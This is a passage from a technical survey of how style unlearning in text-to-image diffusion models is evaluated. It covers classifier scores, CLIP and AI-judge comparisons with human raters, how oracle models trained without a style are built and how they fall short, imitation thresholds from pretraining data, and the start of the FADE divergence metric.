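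Other papers test real artists instead of using UnlearnCanvas, usually with ordinary Stable Diffusion. *ActErase* (2026) removes Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso, and uses 50 prompts per artist and a different style classifier. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) erases 100 artists and replaces the classifier with CLIP. It averages the similarity between prompts such as "Image in the style of Van Gogh" and the images they produce, and counts a lower average as better erasure. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) also uses a CLIP score, for 50 artists. A similarity score has no natural threshold for counting a style as gone, so it can't be converted into a UA.

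Even FID measures different things in different papers because the reference images differ. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) measures the distance to images from the original, unmodified model, so its FID shows how much a method changed the output. Komaei Koma and colleagues use everyday photographs from MS-COCO in their nudity tests, so their FID is closer to a measure of realism.

Prompts are another source of variation. UnlearnCanvas prompts closely follow the training captions, which makes the test tidy but narrow. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts and found that no method was best on all six of its criteria. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, lists ten artists' styles among those concepts and argues that a simple prompt is insufficient because people can describe the same target in different words. A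 later section covers prompts designed to defeat the unlearning, which are an even harder test.

### What counts as a success

In the invented example, 980 of the 1,000 images counted as successes. We know only that the classifier didn't label them "Van Gogh". They might be plain photographs of dogs, dogs in the style of Monet, or coloured noise, and UA would be 98 percent in each case.

Swapping one style for another is common, and some methods do it on purpose. For the 2024 tests, Zhang and colleagues set UCE to replace each style with the next one in alphabetical order. *SPARE* (2026) picks a random replacement from the retained styles, for example overwriting "Van Gogh" with "Meta Physics", another of the Fotor filters. If the swap works, UA is perfect. Cho and colleagues' oracles also produced a substitute style for Van Gogh prompts, so a swap isn't wrong in itself. But a style picked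 at random or by alphabetical order would match the oracle's substitute only by chance.

Broken images are a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues found that after SalUn was used to unlearn Monet, some images prompted with "Monet" didn't contain the requested object. The retention scores, IRA and CRA, don't measure this damage because Zhang and colleagues define them using only prompts unrelated to the forgotten style. A method could ruin every image of a dog prompted in the Monet style and still have perfect scores on all three measures.

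The classifier can't flag a ruined picture either, because it has no label for one. When Zhang and colleagues used ESD to remove objects, the resulting images often had no identifiable subject, and the object classifier labelled most of them "Sea" or "Trees".

The benchmark's object classifier can fix part of this. An evaluator can run it on the images prompted with the forgotten style and report how many still show the right subject. Publishing the styles that the style classifier assigned to those images would also help. If it labels 900 out of 1,000 as Monet, the method has replaced one painter's style with another's. If the labels are scattered, someone should look at the images.

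Scoring only the classifier's first choice also counts an image as a full success when the erased artist ranks second. ActErase found that this score barely separated the methods, so it also reports how often the erased artist was among the classifier's top three or top five choices. For one artist, a competing method called ConceptPrune had a perfect first-choice score because the classifier never ranked the artist first, yet the artist was among the top five for 48 percent of the images. This may mean that traces of the style survived, although a classifier with few similar artists to choose from might list the right one anyway.

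### Embeddings, language models and people as judges

The WikiArt results showed that a trained classifier is much less reliable for real artists, so researchers who remove their styles need another judge.

CLIP is the option that needs the fewest resources. It turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how close they are. According to *EGLOCE* (2026), CLIP captures what a picture shows much better than the fine texture that makes up a style, such as Van Gogh's brushstrokes. EGLOCE uses CLIP to steer images away from a concept, and it brought only limited improvement for artists' styles. The paper suggests that the steering may have lowered the images' CLIP similarity to the artist's name without changing how they look to a person. If so, methods that aim for a low CLIP score could achieve one while the style stays visible. This is a proposed explanation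 for one method's weak results, not a measurement of how often CLIP and human viewers disagree. By contrast, Komaei Koma and colleagues found CLIP good enough at spotting the benchmark's styles to guide their training.

Other embeddings represent style more directly, placing pictures in the same style close together whatever their subject. An evaluator can use them to compare an output with the artist's real paintings instead of the artist's name. This should suit the task better than ordinary CLIP, but a low similarity could still mean either a plain photograph or a broken image. Evaluators should first check such a score against human judgments of unlearned images, since it may match human judgments of intact paintings but not of damaged ones.

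LPIPS, which uses an image-recognition network to measure how different two pictures look, has the same weakness. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares outputs with the erased artist's real works and treats a higher LPIPS as stronger removal. EGLOCE compares outputs with the original model's images and says that a lower value means a larger deviation, which is backwards because LPIPS is a distance.

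Several 2026 papers instead show the image to a general-purpose AI model and ask it about the artist. EGLOCE uses ChatGPT 5.1, Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure uses GPT-5, and Concept Removal Guidance uses GPT-4o. These models can recognize many artists without special training, but the three papers' scores aren't comparable because each uses a different judge. Concept Removal Guidance also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL, and the exact ranking of the methods changed with the judge.

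The same paper provides a rare direct comparison with people. The researchers removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using five methods that act while the image is being generated, including their own, CRG. Thirty participants each viewed 100 images per method and chose the artist from among Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. GPT-4o did a similar task.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised by GPT-4o | Van Gogh recognised by people | Other artists recognised by GPT-4o | Other artists recognised by people |
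|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 83.7% | 90% | 80.3% |
| SAFREE | 40% | 41.8% | 74% | 81.4% |
| TraSCE | 40% | 43.4% | 70% | 81.5% |
| Negative prompting | 40% | 37.6% | 74% | 81.6% |
| DNG | 15% | 30.4% | 70% | 72.4% |
| CRG | 10% | 25.9% | 78% | 82.0% |

Human participants and GPT-4o both rank CRG first and DNG second on removal, with the other three methods well behind. But people still chose Van Gogh for about a quarter of CRG's images, compared with a tenth for GPT-4o. Part of that gap may arise because participants had to pick one of five names, so someone who saw no trace of any of the five artists would still have picked Van Gogh about one time in five. GPT-4o's scores are also coarse. The researchers used 100 prompts for five artists, and every removal score is a multiple of five points, which suggests about 20 Van Gogh images per method. If so, CRG and DNG differ by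 only one image in GPT-4o's scores.

GPT-4o and people disagreed about side effects on the other four artists. GPT-4o's recognition of these artists fell by 12 to 20 points after every method. People's recognition fell only after DNG and rose slightly after the other methods. The paper describes the human results as aligned with GPT-4o's, which is fair for the erased style but not for the retained ones. GPT-4o may have detected changes that people overlooked, or it may have been misled by changes that don't matter to people. The averages don't show which explanation is right, because they don't show whether GPT-4o and people disagreed about the same images.

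Human raters could judge things that a style classifier can't measure, such as whether a picture is broken or whether it is in any artist's style at all. Their form would have to let them report this, with "none of these" as an option. Having people rate every image would take a lot of work. If 30 participants each rate six sets of 100 images, that is 18,000 judgments for one removed style, and UnlearnCanvas has 50 styles to test. It is more realistic to score every image with the classifier and ask people to check a random sample of those counted as successes.

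## How to train an oracle model that never saw the style

A style classifier can establish that a picture doesn't look like a Van Gogh, but checking whether it looks like what a model trained without any Van Goghs would have produced requires training such a model, the oracle. The evaluator takes the full model's starting weights, removes the style's pictures from the training set, fine-tunes on the rest with the same settings, and repeats the process with other random seeds. Most of these steps involve a choice that affects what the oracle can be used for.

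Two groups have published oracles for UnlearnCanvas. Cho and colleagues built theirs for their metric, FADE. Murata and colleagues built theirs for GUDA, their data attribution method, which traces pictures to the training data behind them.

| | FADE oracles | GUDA oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Styles missing from each oracle | Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh together | One |
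| Number of oracles | Three, with the same data but different seeds | 16, one for each of 16 styles |
| How prompts refer to a style | By name | By a description of how it looks |

The GUDA styles are the first 16 in alphabetical order, from Abstractionism to Defoliation. None of them is Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, so we cannot compare the two recipes directly on any style.

### The starting checkpoint

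Strictly defined, an oracle is trained from random weights on the retain set alone. Both groups instead fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an approach that Murata and colleagues describe as a practical proxy. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned about Van Gogh from the web (see the next section), so the proxy represents only a model whose fine-tuning data lacked the style.

The full model and the oracle have to start from the same checkpoint, or some of the differences between them will come from the starting weights. Fine-tuning the full model on the retain set doesn't produce an oracle, because the full model has already seen the style and more training on other pictures may not erase it.

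GUDA trains only the network that predicts noise and freezes the text encoder and the component that compresses pictures. All the models therefore turn a given prompt into the same vectors and a given picture into the same compressed version. If two models receive the same noisy picture and prompt, any difference in their predictions comes from the noise-predicting network.

### One missing style or three

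Cho and colleagues trained each oracle without three styles (Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh) but removed only one style from each unlearned model. With three seeds, they needed three oracles instead of the nine required for a separate oracle per style. But even a perfect unlearning method wouldn't quite match the oracle, because the oracle also lacks the other two styles.

If the method removes only Van Gogh, the unlearned model should still have everything it learned from the 800 Monet and Picasso pictures, which the oracle never saw. An oracle that lacked only Van Gogh might respond to his name with something borrowed from the Monet filter. The oracle that lacks all three styles can't do that, so a method that reproduced the borrowing exactly would score worse. The effect may be small, since 57 filters remain, including Impressionism and Cubism. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't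 help measure the effect, because all three oracles lack the same styles.

The distortion is easier to see in prompts for other styles. In a test of Van Gogh removal, a good unlearned model still draws a proper Monet, and the oracle does not. This may partly explain why the reported accuracy on non-target styles is 98 percent for the full model but 93 percent for the oracles. If the 49 non-target styles include the two others that the oracle never saw, an oracle that matched the full model on the remaining 47 would score about 94 percent, which would account for most of the drop.

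The simplest remedy is to train each oracle without just one style, as in GUDA. Unlearning all three styles from the full model would also make the comparison fair. To find out how much the mismatch matters, one could train another oracle that leaves out only Van Gogh and check whether prompts with his name produce similar images from it and the original oracle.

Leaving out a style also gives the oracle less training data, which could itself change its output. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on data attribution, controls for this by comparing the effect of deleting a coherent group of paintings and retraining with the effect of deleting equally many at random. In UnlearnCanvas, the control model would lose 400 random pictures, six or seven from each style. If its dogs in the Cubism style differ from the full model's as much as the oracle's do, the missing style isn't the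 reason for the oracle's difference.

### Matching the number of updates

Murata and colleagues trained the full model and every oracle for 10,000 updates, with 32 pictures per update and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They call this exposure matching. As fine-tuning continues, a model moves further from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generally gets better at imitating the filters. If the full model had 10,000 updates and the oracle only 5,000, the oracle would probably be worse at Cubism, Crayon and everything else. A model unlearned from the full one would look far from the oracle even if the removal were perfect.

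An oracle has a smaller training set than the original model, so the two can't match in both the number of updates and the number of passes through the data. In 10,000 updates, a model trained on 24,000 stylised pictures uses each one about 13.3 times. An oracle trained on 23,600 pictures, with one style left out, uses each about 13.6 times, which is 1.7 percent more training on the retained styles. Leaving out three styles raises the difference to about 5 percent. If the evaluator matches the number of passes instead, the oracle missing one style gets 167 fewer updates. For one style out of 60, either choice is probably harmless.

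The choice matters more when the groups are large. GUDA's other experiment used CIFAR-10, where leaving out one of the ten classes removes a tenth of the data. The researchers trained for 2,400 passes. Without an adjustment, the full model would have received about 469,000 updates and each oracle about 422,000. They evened this out by dropping one randomly chosen class from the full model's data in every pass. As a result, the full model trains on each picture in about nine passes out of ten, while an oracle trains on all of its pictures in every pass.

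An oracle added to existing benchmark scores should train for the same number of steps as the full model. Zhang and colleagues chose their full model by classifier score from copies saved during fine-tuning, so an oracle trained for 10,000 steps wouldn't necessarily match it. Choosing the oracle the same way might yield a copy from a different step, and the score would include a style that the oracle is supposed to get wrong.

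### Names or descriptions in the captions

Captions in UnlearnCanvas include the filter's name, so an oracle fine-tuned without a style's pictures doesn't see that style's name during fine-tuning either. When an evaluator prompts the oracle with that name, the result depends partly on how the model handles an unfamiliar label or, for a famous painter, one that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the training pictures from the effect of the name.

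Murata and colleagues therefore replaced the names with descriptions. They showed sample pictures from each style to Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that can describe images, and asked for words about the visual style but not the objects. Then they scored each descriptor $d$ for each style $s$:

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \frac{\text{freq}(d,s)}{\sqrt{\text{support}(d)}}$$

Here $\text{freq}(d,s)$ is how often the descriptor appeared for that style, and $\text{support}(d)$ is the number of styles for which it appeared regularly. If "intricate" appeared 12 times for the Bricks filter but was also common in three other styles, it would score 12 divided by 2, or 6. A word that appeared only eight times, but only for Bricks, would score 8 and rank higher. The researchers excluded descriptors that occurred in more than 20 styles and kept the top five for each style.

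Each training caption combines an object with three of the five descriptors, for example "A depiction of Trees, artistic style featuring psychedelic, wavy lines, chaotic texture". The test prompts use a different sentence pattern and shuffle the descriptors, so a model can't do well just by recognising the wording of its captions.

With these captions, an oracle can use words it learned from other styles when the prompt asks for the missing one. One description of Abstractionism is "energetic, impasto, vertical". An oracle trained without the Abstractionism pictures can still learn "energetic" from the Crayon captions and "impasto" from the Blossom Season captions. The difference between its output and the full model's then depends less on whether the oracle was trained on the word "Abstractionism" and more on what the full model learned from the Abstractionism pictures.

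The descriptions are vague, however. One description for Crayon, "whimsical, energetic, varied", would fit plenty of other filters. Even the full model sometimes produced a mixture of styles from such prompts, which would make the benchmark's style classifier much less useful. Methods such as ESD and UCE also usually take a name as the target to erase. For a test of unlearning, it would make sense to caption every picture with both a name and a description and try both kinds of prompt, since users can type either.

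### Why one oracle isn't enough

A second training run on the same data gives a slightly different oracle. With only one, an evaluator can't tell which of its quirks come from the missing style and which from chance. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured this variation for small language models that had learned invented facts. They retrained their oracles several times and checked how far the log-probability of each fact moved. For about nine facts in ten, it moved by no more than 0.93 nats, so the probability changed by a factor of up to 2.5. In the noisiest family of models, the corresponding factor was about 18. They therefore avoid the phrase "exact oracle" and treat any single retraining as one draw among many.

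The number of seeds an evaluator needs depends on the size of the effect. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports retraining with five seeds on post-impressionist paintings after removing the top 2 percent of contributors, ranked by aesthetic score. The average aesthetic score of the generated pictures fell by 1.85 percent, with a spread of 2.29 points, so a single run could easily have shown an increase. Leaving out a whole style changes the response to that style's prompts far more visibly, so three seeds may be plenty to detect that change. Measuring small side effects on other styles would take more.

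The three oracles in Cho and colleagues' experiment also vary less than they would if trained from random weights, because they all start from the same checkpoint. Only things like the order of the pictures and the random noise differ between seeds. Their agreement shows that the result is stable for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but an oracle built on another checkpoint might respond to "Van Gogh" quite differently.

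### What it costs

Murata and colleagues report that preparing their 16 oracles took 43 hours and 15 minutes on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, or about 2.7 hours each. At that rate, one oracle for each of the 60 styles would take about 160 hours, or roughly a week, and three seeds per style would take about 490 hours. A full set of oracles would have been a small addition to the around 60,000 GPU-hours that Zhang and colleagues used for all the experiments in the original benchmark, though their hardware was slower.

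Training from random weights takes much more compute. The CIFAR-10 oracles were trained this way and took about 21 hours each, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the model doesn't handle text. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model on nine million photographs and almost no art. It took 11,432 hours on A100 GPUs, which is relatively little for this kind of model. They put CommonCanvas at 73,800 hours and Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 150,000.

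These hours aren't equivalent, because an A100 is slower than an H100, but the difference is small compared with a gap of several thousand times. Retraining Stable Diffusion 1.4 once for each of 60 styles would take nine million GPU-hours. In practice, an evaluator can train an oracle for every style in a fine-tuning collection, or perhaps one oracle for a model trained from random weights.

### What an oracle draws for a style it never saw

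Cho and colleagues prompted their three oracles for all 20 objects in each of the three missing styles. The Monet prompts produced pictures in a broad mixture of red and blue watercolours. The Picasso prompts produced dark browns and blues with wave patterns in the background, and the Van Gogh pictures were similar but a cooler blue. Each substitute style persisted across objects and seeds, so the consistency described earlier for Van Gogh also holds for Monet and Picasso.

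The style classifier almost never classified these substitutes as the unseen style, so the oracles had an unlearning accuracy of 99 or 100 percent. Models unlearned with ESD also scored 100 percent, but their pictures had hardly any style. FADE, which a later section explains, distinguishes the oracles from the ESD models.

The oracle's behaviour makes sense given its training data. Nearly every caption that ends in "style" belongs to a filtered picture. The only exceptions are the 400 original photographs, fewer than one picture in 50, whose captions say "photo style". Training on this collection therefore does little to link an unfamiliar style name to a plain photograph. The text encoder probably places "Van Gogh" near some of the style names in the training data, and the network draws on what it learned for those. This would also explain why different seeds lead to the same substitute,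 but nobody has tested it directly.

Many unlearning researchers nevertheless treat a plain picture as the right answer. Cheng and colleagues, for example, write that a picture prompted with an erased style "should not contain any painting style". That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a model from imitating someone, but it is doubtful that a model that never saw the style would produce such a picture. Murata and colleagues' results point the same way. When they tried to approximate their oracles by unlearning, redirecting the missing style to a similar retained one worked better than just deleting the style words from the prompt.

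If a model renders every other style properly but generates a neutral image for "Van Gogh", an observer can guess that someone removed his style. Cho and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

The same thing happens with text. Using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, Cho and colleagues asked language models what one author's father did for a living. Oracles that had never seen the answer all made plausible guesses (dermatologist, videographer or massage therapist), though one gave "a professional videographer" about 180 times the probability that another did. Unlearned models often repeated a single word or said that they couldn't answer.

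Consistent replacements alone don't prove that a model has unlearned a style, however. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) examined what various methods replace an erased concept with. ESD's replacements varied from picture to picture. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the concept, often produced one consistent alternative. So did a method that uses task vectors, the weight changes that come from learning a concept. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the unlearned model produces the same substitute as the oracle.

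What a model draws in place of the missing style also depends on what else is in its training data. Ren and colleagues tried to make their photograph-only model produce Van Gogh's style through textual inversion, a technique that searches for a new "word" whose vector makes a model reproduce a set of example pictures. The model couldn't produce the style even with his paintings as the examples. Such a model has learned no other painting styles, so it may produce a photograph when prompted with "Van Gogh". The evidence so far suggests that a model trained on dozens of other styles would produce a picture in one of those styles instead.

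## Whether the oracle is really free of the style

Both published sets of UnlearnCanvas oracles start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on a huge collection of web images. This pretraining covered the famous painters thoroughly. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of Van Gogh images in the training data at about 213,000. An UnlearnCanvas oracle for the Van Gogh style is fine-tuned without 400 filtered photographs, but it keeps whatever the network learned from those 213,000 images.

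Murata and colleagues acknowledge this and call their oracle a practical "fine-tuning LOGO" (leave-one-group-out) proxy. For some purposes, the proxy is the right comparison. If a company fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on licensed pictures and a contributor withdraws, the company needs to know how its model would behave without that contributor's pictures, and it never promised to undo the original web training. But the proxy can't show how Stable Diffusion would behave if Van Gogh's paintings had never been in its data, which is closer to what the artists suing Stability AI care about.

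The problem is worst for the oracles that Cho and colleagues trained without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. On Verma and colleagues' lists, Monet has the most captions of any classical artist, and Van Gogh has the most of any modern artist. The problem is smaller for Murata and colleagues' 16 styles because none is that of a named painter, but their prompts describe styles with terms such as "impasto" and "watercolor effect", which Stable Diffusion learned from real art. Those descriptions may draw on pretraining more than an obscure filter name like "Blue Blooming" would.

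### What the style test detects

Cho and colleagues' oracles pass the style test almost perfectly, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 had plenty of data to learn all three painters from. This suggests that the classifier detects Fotor's version of Van Gogh and would miss other versions. But the score could also be the result of fine-tuning changing what the painter's name produces.

The classifier's training supports the inference, because its only examples of "Van Gogh" are stock photographs with one filter applied. In the WikiArt experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a classifier trained on real paintings recognised only 56.7 percent of the imitations from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0. A classifier trained on filtered photographs should be even less likely to recognise imitations of real paintings.

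The oracles' sample images favour the other explanation. Cho and colleagues call the oracle's style "incorrect" by comparison with the filter, but brown and blue pictures with waves behind the subject don't sound like good imitations of van Gogh either. The same oracles also drew waves for Picasso, so the waves are probably not a trace of *The Starry Night*. Fine-tuning may have taught the network to apply something like a filter when a prompt contains the word "style". If so, a prompt without that word, such as "an oil painting by Vincent van Gogh", might still produce a much better imitation.

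An evaluator could check this without any new training by running the classifier on Van Gogh pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as released. If the classifier rarely labels them "Van Gogh", the test can't detect the style that the model learned from the web. The evaluator could also prompt an existing oracle for a dog in the style of a made-up name. If the result has the same brown and blue waves, the words "Van Gogh" have lost most of their connection with the painter, at least in that kind of prompt. Without such checks, an oracle's score of 99 percent shows only that it doesn't reproduce the filter when prompted in the benchmark's wording.

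The leftover knowledge also complicates the comparison with unlearned models. ESD pushes a model away from everything it associates with the words "Van Gogh", whether that came from the filter or the web. A successfully unlearned model may therefore retain less of the style than the oracle, and a measure of distance from the oracle would count the extra loss as an error.

### How many pictures it takes to imitate a style

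An evaluator who wanted a stricter oracle would have to remove the painter from the pretraining data, and would need to know how many missed pictures are too many. Verma and colleagues tried to estimate this. Their imitation threshold for a concept $j$, such as one artist's style, is

$$k_j^{*} = \min\{\,k : \text{a model trained on } k \text{ images of } j \text{ recognisably reproduces } j\,\}$$

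The direct way to find it is to train many models, each with a different number of the same artist's images. Even an efficient search over 100,000 images would need about 17 models, which the paper estimates would cost $10 million in total. The researchers instead compared many artists within existing models, treating an artist with 150 training images as a stand-in for a better-known artist whose images had been cut to 150.

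They assembled four sets of 400 concepts each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For every artist, they searched the training captions for the name, then used image embeddings to discard pictures that weren't art or didn't resemble the artist's known work. They needed this filter because, across the concepts, only about 60 percent of the images with a name in the caption showed that person or style. They then generated 1,000 images per artist, using five prompts with 200 random seeds per prompt.

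The imitation score uses CSD, a style embedding, to measure how close those images are to the artist's training images. The artists are sorted by number of training images, and a change-detection algorithm finds the points where the average score jumps. The threshold is the number of training images at the first jump.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
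| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues put the threshold for imitation at 200 to 600 images and conclude that the models cannot imitate a concept with fewer than 200. Their thresholds for art are lower, from 112 to 241, so a model may be able to imitate an artist with fewer than 200 images. An art expert rated images for 20 artists, half on each side of the threshold, and agreed with the method for 95 percent of them, which is encouraging but is one person's judgment of a small sample.

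The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that artists are interchangeable, so two artists with the same number of images would be equally easy to imitate. In a test of this assumption, artists whose image counts differed by less than ten had average score differences close to zero (−0.0088 for classical artists and −0.0013 for modern ones). But positive and negative differences cancel in an average, so individual artists could still differ a lot.

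They also assume that nothing else affects both an artist's image count and the imitation score. Fame could easily affect both, since the text encoder probably saw famous names more often too. The scoring may also favor artists with more images, because it uses only the ten training images most similar to the generated ones. An artist with 20,000 images has far more chances of a close match than an artist with 50, even if the imitations are equally good.

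The third assumption is that the model learns equally well from every image. Verma and colleagues found reason to doubt this in their celebrity data. It contained 706 images of Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold, but only six showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly. Similarly, a model probably learns more about an artist's style from a clean scan of a painting than from a photograph of a crowded gallery.

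Even as a rough guide, the result suggests that filtering out a famous painter would be difficult. If a developer deleted 99.9 percent of the 213,000 Van Gogh images, 213 would remain, still above the threshold of 198 for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Getting below the threshold still wouldn't be enough for an oracle, which should show no influence from the missing pictures. The scores also keep improving after the first jump, and for modern artists in version 1.5, the algorithm found a second jump at 4,821 images.

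The art thresholds apply to pretraining on billions of images, so they don't show how many pictures a model needs to learn a style from UnlearnCanvas. The benchmark has 400 images per style, which is above all the thresholds, but each style also makes up about one stylised picture in 60, and the model trains on each picture many times. According to *StyleGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting artists from imitation, people often copy a style by fine-tuning an ordinary generator on as few as 20 works. An oracle fine-tuned on a collection of real art could therefore learn the forbidden style from a few dozen pictures left in by mistake.

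### Routes that a search for the name would miss

A developer who searched the captions for an artist's full name would miss images whose captions use a shorter one. In Verma and colleagues' data, Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have only 19 images, yet Stable Diffusion imitated him well. He often appears in the captions as just "Mossa", and a search for that name found 15,850 more images. A similar search raised the count for Nicolas Toussaint Charlet from 78 to more than 600.

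Many pictures have no name in the caption. Verma and colleagues ran face recognition on 100,000 random images from the training data, looking for ten celebrities. They matched 52 images to Abraham Lincoln, only one of which had his name in the caption. Across all ten celebrities, six of 120 matches had the right name. They consider their caption search adequate because the missed images of any one person make up at most 0.051 percent of the sample. But for someone trying to remove Lincoln, it matters more that the search missed 51 of the 52 matches. At that rate, it would miss about 1.17 million images of him in the full dataset. Some of the matches may be lookalikes, but even if a fair number were, the search would still have missed most of the pictures of Lincoln.

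As far as these studies show, nobody has published the same count for paintings, but Van Gogh's work appears on mugs, posters and living-room walls, and people who caption photos of these have little reason to name him. A model learns the style from such photos without linking it to his name, so a test that uses only the name could miss it.

A model can also learn an artist's style from other artists' work. Verma and colleagues' style filter couldn't distinguish the Japanese printmakers Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi, so a model trained without Utamaro could learn much of his style from Yoshitoshi. That would be correct behaviour for an oracle, but an artist who withdrew every picture could still find a good imitation of their work in its output.

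The text encoder is a less obvious source of the style. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. It may place "Van Gogh" near words for thick paint and swirling lines, which would guide an image network that had never trained on his paintings. Verma and colleagues suspect that encoders affect imitation. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion share one encoder and have nearly the same threshold for politicians, 234 or 252 images, whereas version 2.1 has a different encoder and a threshold of 369. But version 2.1 also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect. A strict oracle would also need a text encoder trained without the artist's pictures.

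### Generators trained with almost no art

Ren and colleagues trained a generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on photographs, which goes further than removing one artist. It has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data they estimate to include more than 191 million images containing art.

Even collections of photographs contain some art. Among 10,000 pictures from their source dataset, the researchers found 315 with art in them, such as sculptures, stamps and paintings in the background. They removed pictures with suspicious captions, then used CLIP to find and remove pictures that resembled art. The two filters discarded about a fifth of the collection. A new sample of 10,000 contained 71 pictures with art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and no paintings. A sample of that size can't rule out a rate of about three paintings in 10,000 pictures, which would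 mean some 2,700 among the 9.1 million that remained. If these were spread over many artists, probably few or none of the artists would be near the imitation threshold.

Ren and colleagues also replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained without images. BERT may still have learned from sentences about Van Gogh's brushwork.

They then taught this model the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, about 22 on average. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network, to reproduce the paintings when the prompt contained a new style word. A second term in the loss kept the model's output unchanged when the word was absent. The resulting images had an average CSD similarity of 0.34 to the artist's paintings, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. In a user study, 42 participants preferred the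 adapted model's style in 76.2 percent of comparisons.

That comparison favors the adapter, which learned from example paintings while Stable Diffusion was given only a name. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same kind of adapter for restyling existing images, participants rated the two models about equally. Pretraining on millions of artworks gave Stable Diffusion no clear advantage once both models could learn from examples. Learning a style quickly from a few paintings is therefore weak evidence that a model already contained it, which also matters when testing whether unlearned models can relearn a style.

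StyleAligned, which transfers the look of a reference picture during generation without changing the network's weights, gave a different result. Its CSD similarity was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 on Blank Canvas. The technique seems to depend on what the model can already draw, so it could help to check an oracle. If it produced a convincing Van Gogh from one of Cho and colleagues' oracles, pretraining would be a likely explanation, though the other filters might have helped. A failure would be harder to interpret. Blank Canvas learned from far fewer images than Stable Diffusion, and a weaker model may be worse at copying any unfamiliar look.

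### What a cleaner oracle would need

The easiest improvement is to invent the style. TOFU uses made-up authors in the same way for language models, because no pretraining data can contain facts about them. For images, a programmer could write a new rendering rule, give it a meaningless name and apply it to the UnlearnCanvas photographs. The oracle could still start from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and would take only a few GPU-hours to train.

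An existing image generator would be a poor tool for designing such a style. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) warns that AI-generated artworks can leak human styles from the training data. The paper offers two ways to create styles without any human art, one based on the constraints of the artistic medium and the other guided by natural images. An invented style would still share ingredients such as hatching or thick paint with real ones, so before any fine-tuning, an evaluator should check that the model cannot already produce the style from its new name or a description. This approach would give a clean test of whether a method can remove a style, but the result would be less relevant to real painters' styles, because the invented style would be much simpler and would not appear on the web outside the benchmark.

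Training a small model from random weights avoids the problem of pretraining. Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 oracles were never trained on the missing class, but they don't take prompts, so they can't be used to test what happens when someone asks for a missing style by name. A small text-to-image model trained only on UnlearnCanvas could be used for this, but the dataset was made from 400 photographs, and the model would probably memorise many of them.

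Small models would also allow a direct test of the proxy. A researcher could train one oracle from random weights on data that leaves out one class, and another by pretraining on all the classes and then fine-tuning without that class. Comparing them would show how much pretraining distorts a fine-tuned oracle, at least at that scale.

For the styles of real painters, the best available compromise may be to fine-tune a documented, almost art-free model such as Blank Canvas on UnlearnCanvas, once with all 60 styles and once with 59. Both models would have seen at most a trace of real art in pretraining, and the most demanding step, training the base model, is already done. However, Blank Canvas is a weaker generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its FID on a standard set of everyday photographs is 23.6, compared with 12.5, and its pictures match their prompts less well. Researchers would also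 have to rerun every unlearning method on the new 60-style model, because all the published scores are for models that start from Stable Diffusion.

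## Measuring the distance between an unlearned model and the oracle

An evaluator can see that the styles differ by comparing an unlearned model's Van Gogh pictures with an oracle's, but needs a number to rank several methods or to tell whether a method brought the model closer to the oracle. Cho and colleagues designed FADE to provide that number. It estimates how differently two models respond to the same prompts, without requiring a classifier or a fixed set of correct pictures.

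### How FADE works

Given a prompt $c$, such as "An image of Dogs in Van Gogh style", a generator assigns a probability to every possible picture. A picture that is likely under one model may be very unlikely under another.

The evaluator generates a batch of pictures with the oracle, computes the log-probability that each model gives them, and averages the difference. The average is close to zero if the unlearned model would generate much the same pictures, and large if the oracle generates pictures, such as brown and blue waves, that the unlearned model would hardly ever produce. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another.

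One direction can miss serious faults. Suppose the unlearned model draws the oracle's kind of picture half the time and grey static the other half. It gives the oracle's pictures half the probability they should have, which adds only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the distance. The oracle gives almost no probability to static, so a second batch, drawn from the unlearned model, exposes the fault. FADE adds the two directions:

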